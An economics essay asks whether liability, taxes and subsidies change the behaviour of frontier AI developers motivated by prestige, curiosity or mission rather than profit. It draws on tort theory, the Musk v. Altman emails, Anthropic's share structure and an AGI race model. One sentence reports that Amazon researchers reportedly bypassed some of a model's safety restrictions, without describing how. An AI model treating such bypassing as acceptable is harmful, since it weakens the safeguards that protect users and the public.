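# Do liability, taxes and subsidies work on AI developers motivated by prestige and curiosity?

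## What do liability, taxes and subsidies assume about the people they target?

Liability for harm, taxes, fines and subsidies are financial incentives, meaning rules that change what an action costs or earns without forbidding it. Economists have long recommended them to reduce pollution, road accidents and unsafe products. Lawyers and economists now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. The usual analysis assumes that these companies maximize profit. But some founders and researchers may care more about being first, being admired, or finding out what they can build than about profit, and it isn't obvious that financial incentives will change their behavior.

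### External harm and four ways to correct it

The case for liability, taxes and subsidies starts from what economists call a negative externality, which is harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying frontier AI systems creates risks that the developers do not bear, including the risk of helping terrorists build a bioweapon.

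Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the damage) is $20 million. Another round of safety testing would cost $8 million and cut the chance to 0.5%, lowering the expected harm to $5 million. The testing is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $15 million, which is more than it costs. But if no law makes the developer pay for the damage, the developer considers only the $8 million cost.

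Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Skipping the tests now costs it $20 million on average, while testing costs $13 million ($8 million for the tests plus $5 million in expected damages), so it tests. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities already subject to strict liability in American law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable once their models cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

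Under negligence, the more common rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than a court requires. If the court requires the testing, a developer that tests spends $8 million and owes nothing, while one that skips it still faces $20 million in expected damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, shows that both rules lead to the best level of care, provided the court sets its standard correctly.

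Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose the model is worth only $10 million to its developer and nothing to anyone else. Even with testing, the release costs society $13 million, so it should not happen. Strict liability prevents it because the developer would bear the whole $13 million. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only $8 million, so it still gains by releasing. Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

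A tax equal to the expected harm gives the same incentives as strict liability, but the state collects the money in advance. The developer that skips the tests would pay $20 million and the one that runs them $5 million, whether or not anything goes wrong. As Shavell points out, under strict liability the state only has to measure harm that has happened. To set the tax, it has to estimate harm that may never happen. Weil thinks this is a good reason to tax carbon but not AI, since the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood and the danger added by a particular decision in an AI lab is not. A flat tax on every model would discourage releases without giving developers a reason to test.

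A safety subsidy pays for the precaution. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research, alongside penalties for unsafe development. In the example, a grant of $9 million would make testing profitable. A credit covering half the cost would not persuade a pure profit-seeker who faces no liability, because testing would still lose it $4 million. A subsidy also doesn't stop the release that was worth only $10 million. The best justification for a subsidy is that safety research is a public good, useful to every developer whoever pays for it. Weil therefore expects companies to do too little of it even if they pay for all the harm their own systems cause.

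| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips testing ($ million) | Developer's expected cost if it tests ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 8 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 13 |
| Negligence, with testing as the required care | 20 | 8 |
| Tax equal to expected harm | 20 | 13 |
| Grant of $9 million for testing | 0 | −1 |

### What the standard result takes for granted

Shavell lets *x* stand for spending on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident given that care, and *h* for the harm. The social goal is to minimise *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays for the care and pays *h* whenever an accident happens, so the injurer's expected cost is also *x + p(x)h*. An injurer who minimises their own expected cost therefore minimises the total cost to society.

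For liability to work, the injurer has to know the probability of harm, be able to pay the damages, and treat a dollar of damages as equal to a dollar spent on care. The injurer may misjudge the probability. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a tax on realised harm produces the right decisions when developer and society agree about the risk, but too much release when the developer is more optimistic. The injurer may also be unable to pay the damages, since a company with few assets is partly judgment-proof and cannot lose more than it has.

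The requirement about dollars gets less attention. Shavell simply presumes that firms maximise profits. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer's payoff consists of revenue from selling the algorithm and the developer's own share of any harm, with no term for fame or the pleasure of the work. Weil does notice the problem in the case of governments, writing that liability is a poor way to restrain them, partly because officials typically respond more to political than to economic incentives. The same doubt applies to a founder who responds mainly to something other than money.

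The theory can still cover such people. In Shavell's model of individuals, the benefit someone gets from an activity doesn't have to be money, as long as they would trade it for money at some rate. A glory-seeking founder fits this model well enough, and will take the right amount of care as long as care costs only money.

The trouble starts when care costs glory. Suppose the testing takes three months, a rival would release first, and the founder would pay $30 million to prevent that. Testing now costs the founder $43 million in all, against $20 million for skipping it, and the founder skips it under full strict liability. Society suffers no matching $30 million loss, because somebody gets to be first either way. On these numbers, damages would have to exceed two and a half times the harm before testing became the cheaper choice. (For a founder who wouldn't give up first place at any price,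 no multiple would do.)

### Four motives, four predictions

People who are "not in it for the money" can have different motives. *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (Lam, 2010) draws on 36 interviews and a survey of 735 scientists at British universities. It sorts their motives into "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of the work itself). A fourth motive is a mission, which *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak) defines as whatever about a project makes people value its success beyond the income they get from it, as when doctors care about saving lives. For AI developers, the relevant mission is to benefit the world.

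Lumping people's motives together loses information. *What Makes Them Tick?*, which uses data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates, found that different motives have very different effects on how innovative people are in their jobs.

The money motive gives the textbook prediction: the developer compares $13 million with $20 million and tests. Delay matters only through lost sales.

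Prestige is the wish for recognition from peers, the public or history, including credit for making a discovery first (priority). Unlike money, it depends on rank. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, model an organiser who sorts contestants into ranks to get the most work out of them, and find that the top rank should always hold exactly one person. If one lab takes that position, another has to lose it. Prestige also needs an audience. In their experiments for *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier used the visibility of good deeds to isolate the wish to be well regarded. So a prestige-seeking founder should mind a public scandal far more than a confidential settlement of the same size, and should get little joy from a breakthrough that nobody hears about.

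A curious researcher wants to do the work because it is interesting, even if it brings no status or audience, and so might be content with a model that is never released. Liability applies when a system harms someone, and by then the researcher may already have got what they wanted from training it. Rules that make the experiment itself more expensive, such as a tax on computing power, would influence this person sooner, and an interesting safety problem might too.

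Developers motivated by a mission are the hardest to predict. Someone who wants to benefit the world already takes harm to strangers into account, and might do the testing even if no law required it. But the same person may believe the main danger is a less careful rival building the technology first, in which case the mission gives them a reason to hurry.

*Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, a blog post by Nottingham, raises this doubt about liability. It argues that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the necessary research, that many of them won't simply go to the highest bidder, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat developers as profit-maximisers. A reader replied that the labs need so much capital that they have every reason to keep their investors happy. Both may be right, because the company pays any fine, whatever motivates the people inside it.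 How much a fine constrains those people is an empirical question.

### Price effects and budget effects

Money can change behaviour in two ways. The price effect is the change that occurs when an action becomes more or less expensive relative to others. For example, a developer tests a system before release because releasing it untested now costs more than releasing it tested. The budget effect is the change that occurs when the developer has more or less money to spend.

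A policy can change how much money developers have without changing their incentive to test, or the reverse. A flat levy of $20 million on every developer, careful or careless, makes each one poorer but doesn't change the financial comparison between testing and not testing. A tax on untested releases, with the proceeds shared equally among all developers, leaves the industry as rich as before but makes testing the better deal.

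A profit-maximising company that can borrow freely should show only the price effect. A project that will repay its costs is still worth doing after a flat levy, and somebody will lend the money for it. But if a founder puts every available dollar into the next model, $20 million less means a smaller model. It could also mean less testing, if the founder cuts testing first, so the budget effect may make development both slower and more careless. Money from investors, a parent company, a donor or a state weakens the budget effect in either direction if it lets a developer spend more than it expects to earn.

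Weil proposes a rule that would make the budget effect as strong as possible. Developers of dangerous models would have to carry liability insurance. They could not deploy if they could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. The rule would constrain a founder with no interest in profit as much as any other.

Subsidies work in the same two ways. A grant for testing makes testing cheaper, and if the developer was going to test anyway, it also frees $8 million for something else, perhaps a faster model.

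Liability, taxes and subsidies all assume that money doesn't change a person's other motives. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, describes a simple case in which a worker's effort equals *(b + θ)/c*, where *b* is the bonus for success, *θ* is the value the worker places on success for its own sake, and *c* measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome. An extra dollar of bonus adds the same effort whatever *θ* is, so in this model devoted workers respond to money just as much as indifferent ones. Ghatak lists the idea that the two motives simply add together among the assumptions of standard economics that sometimes fail.

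The most important way these assumptions can fail here is crowding out, in which a payment or fine weakens a motive the person already had. In crowding in, it strengthens that motive. Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that crowding out happens because a reward for a good deed makes it harder to tell why the person did it.

According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), racing against rivals is one reason frontier AI firms underinvest in safety. In a winner-take-all race, the first to finish gets all or most of the prize, in money or prestige, and the losers still bear their costs.

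### What it means for a lever to work

For AI safety, a liability rule, tax or subsidy works if it leads to more safety effort or slower risky development than there would be without it. Raising revenue doesn't count. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose "token taxes", surcharges on the use of AI models, chiefly because automation threatens to erode the tax base. Such a tax could achieve all their aims without making any model safer.

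Compensating victims is welcome, but it doesn't count as working either. Shavell gives the example of car accidents, which produce about half of all tort litigation in the United States. Drivers already have good reason to be careful because they fear being hurt or prosecuted, so the lawsuits may compensate many victims while barely changing how anyone drives. Weil makes a similar complaint about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Weil argues that the cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people and not to reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute goes further, claiming that strict liability under its own bill would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is a prediction about what particular people will do, and it could be wrong even if every victim got paid.

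A policy can pass this test and still be a bad idea. Shavell's theory aims for the lowest total cost of harm and precaution, so a rule that led developers to spend $50 million on testing to avert $15 million of harm would pass the test but waste money. The two halves of the test can also conflict. A subsidy for safety salaries might double a lab's safety staff but also free up money that lets the lab train its next model six months sooner.

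## What motivates the people and companies that build frontier AI?

The founder who would pay $30 million to stay ahead of a rival is hypothetical, and much depends on whether real founders are like that. Nearly everyone who builds frontier AI says they want to benefit humanity, but saying so requires no sacrifice and probably helps with recruiting. Private notes and emails are better evidence of their motives. The best evidence is choices in which someone had to give up money for something else, or something else for money.

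### Founders

Much of the private evidence about developers' motives comes from one lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later launched a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and has made years of emails and notes public.

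In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He could have written that out of a desire to benefit the world or a desire to be first, and his colleagues had trouble telling what motivated him. In September 2017, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, asked him by email: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can.) Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also asked how AGI connected to his political goals, and that they couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

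At the time, the founders were arguing about money and control. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. To raise the money and hire the best people, the founders decided to create a for-profit entity. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control it, and the others were against that. On the stand, Altman said the co-founders felt that no single person should control AGI. He also said that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and to pass control of it to his children after his death. Altman was defending himself, and Musk told the court that he was the one protecting the original safety mission.

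Brockman's journal is harder to discount because he wrote it for himself. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he asked in one entry, which Fortune (2026) quotes from a court order. He also wrote that a deal on Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' freedom to choose and the economics. He wanted money and control, and in this case both were reasons to refuse Musk. (Fortune dates the entry to September 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives August 2018, which fits poorly with Musk leaving the board that year.) The journal also shows that a professed mission can be unreliable. In November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman's notes from that month include the line "if three months later we're doing b corp then it was a lie," a b corp being a for-profit company with a social purpose.

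Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion and that he never invested any of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). He also admitted that he never made a $100,000 donation he had promised in a 2015 email. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he nonetheless testified that he ranks his financial interests below the mission. Musk's lawyer then asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The court never settled what motivated any of them, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

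At OpenAI in 2017, the desires for money and control pushed Brockman in the same direction. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can give up most of their equity and keep their say in how the company is run. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so the pledge would cost each founder about $16 billion and leave about $4 billion. The founders also jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how to vote the special share.

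People who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to arrange things this way. The arrangement is consistent with a mission, a wish for prestige, or a liking for power, but it doesn't show which of these is the motive. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a pledge might not be kept and $4 billion already buys nearly anything that money can buy. Large gifts also bring recognition, and a founder who means to give a fortune to good causes has a strong reason to make it as large as possible first.

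The gifts would leave the founders with little personal stake in the company's profits. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies that each of the seven founders owns roughly 1.4%, or about 10% together. After the gifts, they would own about 2% together. If a court then ordered damages that reduced the company's value by $1 billion, the founders, who hold the most votes, would bear about $20 million of the loss.

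Founders also say different things to different audiences, which can hide a concern for safety as easily as exaggerate it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic is playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound to investors as much like a normal business as possible.

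### Researchers

The researchers themselves may have other motives. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divides AI experts into "intellectualists", who think AI is worth developing for its own sake, and "societalists", who want to develop it for its effects on society. Baum argues that the intellectualist outlook comes from the norms of computer science, where researchers earn grants and publications for work their peers find intellectually important, and many consider its social consequences someone else's responsibility. Baum quotes Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, who called building machines with general intelligence "the grand dream of artificial intelligence."

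An intellectualist may be motivated by curiosity or by the esteem of colleagues, and the difference matters because esteem depends on what colleagues admire. For years, the desire for esteem kept researchers away from ambitious AI. Baum cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided the subject because they might "risk losing our respectability." Baum's account is based on reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many intellectualists there are. It also predates AI companies being worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

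Economists have tried to measure how much money scientists will give up for the freedom to do science. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had just been looking for jobs. He compared the different offers that each person received, rather than one scientist's pay with another's, because the ablest scientists tend to get both high salaries and the freedom to publish, which would make freedom seem to cost nothing. Suppose a biologist can choose between $80,000 at a firm that keeps its findings secret and $60,000 at one that lets her publish. Her ability is the same in both cases, so the $20,000 gap must come from differences between the jobs.

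On average, firms that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Firms that let researchers choose their own projects, or continue old ones, also paid less. Scientists may value this freedom at more than the pay gap, because firms that publish also hear of new discoveries earlier, which raises pay if they share the gains with their staff. But publications help people get better jobs later, so part of the 25% may be an investment in future income.

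Even taken at face value, the result describes people who will give up a quarter of their pay and might not give up half. They put a price on their science, and the theory of liability requires nothing more. The average also hides differences between people. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs that allowed publishing and higher-paid jobs that forbade it. Some were unwilling to give up publishing. An earlier version of the paper, which drew on 1,400 life scientists, found that the price they put on publishing varied widely.

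*A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industrial jobs had a weaker taste for academic science than their classmates and cared more about salary and access to resources. In AI, the key resource is computing power, and the big companies have most of it. A researcher may therefore join the richest laboratory purely out of curiosity, because the most interesting experiments are only possible there.

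None of these studies covers AI researchers, whose pay is on a different scale. Nottingham's claim that the best research leads won't simply go to the highest bidder is plausible, but refused offers would not prove it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the November offer price implies a valuation well over a trillion dollars. An employee with shares who turned down a rival's higher salary that summer may have been devoted to the mission, or may have expected to make more money by staying.

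### Companies and investors

Whatever the founders and researchers want, they need other people's money, and many observers expect that need to determine what the companies do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and Mowshowitz put its cash before then at $131 billion. Together, these two sums cover a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers or more investors.

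Other laboratories are in a similar position. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI created its for-profit arm because donations wouldn't pay for the computers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that pressure from the stock market will reshape how Anthropic behaves, and that the company will prioritize the cost of its coding tool over new capabilities in the near term.

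The legal form of these companies doesn't settle what motivates them. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which Nottingham calls at most "mission-constrained profit-maximizers". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty doesn't specify how to weigh the three, so directors can make very different choices. Outsiders can't easily infer a company's motives from its conduct either. Nottingham took free AI accounts for students as a sign of altruism, but a reader replied that such offers can also win paying customers, since he was still paying for Photoshop 20 years after Adobe gave it to him for free in college.

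A company can need capital without maximizing profit, just as a newspaper owner who wants influence still has to pay the printers. Investors will keep funding a company if it earns enough or looks promising enough. Beyond that, the people in charge have some choice, and Anthropic's leaders seem to have a fair amount. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. It could use such a surplus for longer testing or for a bigger model.

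Shareholders usually limit this freedom by voting out directors who waste their money. Anthropic's structure largely removes that threat.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
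| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Founders who keep control of their companies haven't necessarily given up on profit. According to data that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept limited voting power because they expect founders to make them money. Even when investors can't outvote the founders, a low share price can hurt the company by making new capital more expensive and employees' shares less valuable.

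Some of Anthropic's largest investors want its business, not just a high return on their shares. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock privately alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for instance, supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and has bought about $1 billion of stock. A supplier like this earns money whenever Anthropic expands, even if the expansion never pays off for ordinary shareholders. Its contracts also give it rights over payments and financing that its shares do not, although Zinner points out that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

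### Who decides on speed and safety

In most companies the board picks the chief executive, and the executives and senior researchers decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. OpenAI's founders once planned to give the board a more direct role. In 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

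At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, in which the founders have a majority, elects the other three. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. The four in office are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He concludes that the founders will largely run the company, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Co-founder Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela, also a co-founder, is president and chairs the board. So the motives of the seven founders, who have promised to give away most of their money, probably matter most for Anthropic's daily decisions.

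Employees have influence beyond their votes on a few matters. If fewer than 100 people can lead this research, as Nottingham believes, a handful of resignations could delay a model. Researchers also have some choice over whether to work on a safety problem or something else.

Investors without votes can also have influence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the company turned them off for everyone. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the order was prompted by conversations between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Amazon's researchers had reportedly bypassed some of one model's safety restrictions.

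Different motives may drive different decisions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. The other measures in "Pacing the Frontier", a slowdown plan named after an open letter by AI company employees, would have to bind the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Outside evaluators cost money and reduce the company's privacy somewhat, while slowing down alone could make Anthropic fall behind. Founders who cared about safety and prestige more than money would accept the evaluators and refuse to slow down alone, but so might founders who cared only about money, since a laboratory that falls behind also loses customers.

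## How does a developer that wants to win rather than profit respond to a tax or fine?

Developers that want to win and developers that want profit will often behave alike, because winning is usually profitable. A tax should make them behave differently. The economists Naudé and Dimitri (2020) modeled a race to develop AGI in which a team can have either goal. Surprisingly, if teams can spend only what they expect to earn, a tax in this model slows a win-seeking team more than a profit-seeking one.

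### How much each team invests

The model is a winner-take-all race in which teams spend money on research and at most one of them builds AGI. Suppose for now that only one team is active. If it invests *x*, its probability of winning is *ax/(b + x)*, where *a* is the best chance the team's technology allows, however much it spends, and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each extra dollar raises that probability by less than the one before. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, investing 0.1 gives the team a 40% chance, and investing 0.7 gives it a 70% chance.

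Let *V* be the money the winner receives and *c* the cost of one unit of investment. (Naudé and Dimitri set *V* to 1.) The team's expected profit is then *aVx/(b + x) − cx*.

A team that only wants to win, and merely has to break even, keeps investing until its expected profit falls to zero, because more investment always improves its chances. Setting *aVx/(b + x)* equal to *cx* and dividing both sides by *x* gives *aV/(b + x) = c*, so the win-seeker invests

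*x = aV/c − b*.

A profit-seeker stops earlier, when one more unit of investment adds only as much expected prize money as it costs. Another unit raises the chance of winning by *ab/(b + x)²*, so the profit-seeker stops when *abV/(b + x)² = c*, which gives

*x = √(abV/c) − b*.

If *V* and *c* are both 1, the win-seeker invests 0.70 and the profit-seeker invests 0.18. The win-seeker has a 70% chance of success, compared with 52% for the profit-seeker, but gives up an expected profit of 0.33 for that higher chance.

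### Taxing the prize and charging a flat fee

Suppose the government takes half the prize. The win-seeker cuts its investment from 0.70 to 0.30, a fall of 57%, and the profit-seeker cuts its investment from 0.18 to 0.10, a fall of 45%. The formulas imply that a smaller prize makes the win-seeker cut back more with other numbers too, as long as both teams invest something. This is true both in absolute terms and as a share of the original investment.

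The win-seeker spends all its expected prize money on research, so the tax reduces its research only by shrinking its budget. If the government gave the team a lump sum of 0.35, which is the tax it would expect to pay if it still invested 0.70, the win-seeker would go back to investing 0.70. The profit-seeker would keep the 0.35 and still invest 0.10. So a government that returns the proceeds of a tax to the industry to ease the burden could undo the tax's whole effect on developers who only want to win.

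A tax on computing power that doubled the cost *c* would have the same effect as halving the prize *V*, because investment depends only on the ratio of *V* to *c*. A fine for harm done by the winning system also works like a tax on the prize, since only the winner expects to pay it.

A flat fee for entering the race works differently. If the fee is 0.1, the profit-seeker pays it out of its expected profit of 0.33 and still invests 0.18, because the fee doesn't depend on how much it invests. The win-seeker has no profit to pay it from, so it has to cut its investment to 0.58. A higher fee would cut the win-seeker's investment further, and at a fee of 0.33 both teams would invest 0.18. Neither would enter if the fee were any higher.

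An unconditional grant has the opposite effect. If the government gives the win-seeker 0.1, its investment rises from 0.70 to 0.81, while the profit-seeker's doesn't change. A grant for safety work that the team was going to do anyway has the same effect.

Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing the prize at a low rate for an AGI that serves human interests and at up to 100% for the most dangerous kind. In the example, both teams give up once the tax takes 87.5% of the prize.

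### Prestige and outside money

Few founders care only about winning. A more realistic founder wants both money and the credit for being first. Naudé and Dimitri don't include prestige in their payoffs, but it can be added. Suppose the winner receives the money prize of 1 plus recognition that the founder values at 3 and the government can't tax. The founder then invests as much as a profit-seeker would for a prize of 4, which is √(0.8 × 0.1 × 4) − 0.1, or about 0.47.

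If the government takes half the money prize, the founder's total prize falls only from 4 to 3.5, and the founder cuts investment by 8%, from 0.47 to 0.43. Someone who cares only about profit would cut it by 45%. This seems to confirm the suspicion that taxes have little effect on people who want glory.

But a founder who invests 0.43 after the tax can expect only 0.32 in prize money, and prestige doesn't cover the loss of about 0.10. If outside funders cover it, the founder can still invest 0.43. Otherwise, the founder can afford to invest at most 0.30, the same amount as the pure win-seeker. The tax therefore cuts the founder's investment by 8% with outside funding and by 36% without it, so in this example the source of funds matters more than the motive.

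| Developer | No tax | Half the money prize taxed | Flat fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only to win, has to break even | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Wants only profit | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Wants profit and prestige, has outside money | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Wants profit and prestige, has to break even | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Outside money makes no difference if the founder cares less about prestige. A founder who valued prestige at under 1.5 would choose to invest less than 0.30 after the tax, and could pay for that from their own funds.

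Ordinary investors expect a return, so they don't provide outside money in this sense, and they should invest less when a tax halves the prize. But some backers of AI companies, such as the chip suppliers that own shares in Anthropic, have other reasons to invest. A parent company may want the technology for its own products, and a state may want it for its army. Investors who overestimate the prize have the same effect as a donor until they correct their estimate.

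### Rivals and second prizes

When there are two teams, each one's investment lowers the other's chance of winning. Team *i* wins with probability *aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)*, where *xⱼ* is the rival's investment. Naudé and Dimitri show that if both teams want only to win, only the team with the higher value of *a/c − b* invests.

Suppose the leader has the same numbers as before and the follower is identical except that its *a* is 0.6. On its own, the follower would invest 0.50. But once the leader has invested 0.70, each unit the follower spends would bring in less than 0.75 units of expected prize money, so the follower doesn't enter.

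If the leader wants profit instead, it would invest only 0.18 on its own, which isn't enough to keep the follower out. In equilibrium the leader invests 0.15 and the follower 0.35. The follower is then more likely to win, with a 35% chance compared with the leader's 20%. Total investment falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and the chance that anyone builds AGI falls from 70% to 55%. So a leader more interested in profit makes the race slower and brings more teams into it. Whether that is safer depends partly on how teams behave when a disaster caused by one of them would hurt them all.

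Taxing only the leader would backfire in this example. The tax would halve the leader's prize, so the leader could invest at most 0.30, and the untaxed follower would invest 0.50 and overtake it. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that their tax analysis assumes a single government, and that countries would ultimately have to coordinate.

The model predicts that a race between win-seekers will have only one participant unless the teams are exactly tied, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all spending heavily. One possible explanation is outside funding. Another is that a laboratory that is behind can still make money by selling the AI models it has.

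Naudé and Dimitri also add a second prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, and find that it raises investment. If the team has up to a 20% chance of ending up with such a system, and it is worth half as much as AGI, the effect is the same as raising *a* from 0.8 to 0.9. The win-seeker then invests 0.80 instead of 0.70, and the profit-seeker 0.20 instead of 0.18.

They recommend that governments offer second prizes by buying innovative AI systems, hoping to steer well-funded teams toward a safe design. But they also find that a second prize raises the chance that somebody builds AGI, which in their view makes public control more urgent. A government that mainly wants to slow the race therefore has a reason not to offer one.

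### What happens when safety costs money

In the model, a team chooses only how much to invest. The proposed tax depends on how dangerous the resulting AGI is, but the team can't do anything to make it less dangerous. The results therefore show whether a tax slows development, but not whether it makes teams more careful.

A developer that cares about neither money nor safety will still pay for safety if that helps to fund the race. Suppose the team in the example can now spend 0.1 on testing, which lowers the tax from 50% of the prize to 20%. The profit-seeker tests because its expected profit rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The win-seeker also tests, because testing saves more in tax than it costs and so lets it raise its investment in the race from 0.30 to 0.42.

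The result changes if testing also causes a delay that lets the rest of the field catch up a little, so that *a* falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The profit-seeker still tests, because testing raises its expected profit from 0.10 to 0.11. The win-seeker doesn't, because testing would now lower its chance of winning from 60% to 59%. These margins are tiny, but the choices differ because the win-seeker compares only chances of winning, and extra profit can't make up for a lower chance.

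### Firms that want to be big

Economists have long studied companies with goals other than profit. In 1958 William Baumol proposed that large firms maximize sales revenue, as long as profit doesn't fall below an acceptable minimum. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces the idea to letters between Baumol and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Baumol thought managers prefer a bigger company because size affects their pay and the range of activities they control. He also thought falling sales drive away customers, retailers and suppliers of capital.

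Baumol's firm resembles the win-seeker that has to break even, and it also reacts to a flat charge. Suppose a firm can sell *q* units at a price of 10 − *q*, each unit costs 2 to make, overheads are 3, and the owners insist on a profit of at least 12. The firm sells 5 units at a price of 5, which brings in the most revenue possible and leaves a profit of exactly 12. If the government imposes a flat tax of 0.75, the firm has to raise its price to 5.50 and sell 4.5 units to keep its profit at 12. A profit-maximizing firm would charge 6 and sell 4 units before and after the tax.

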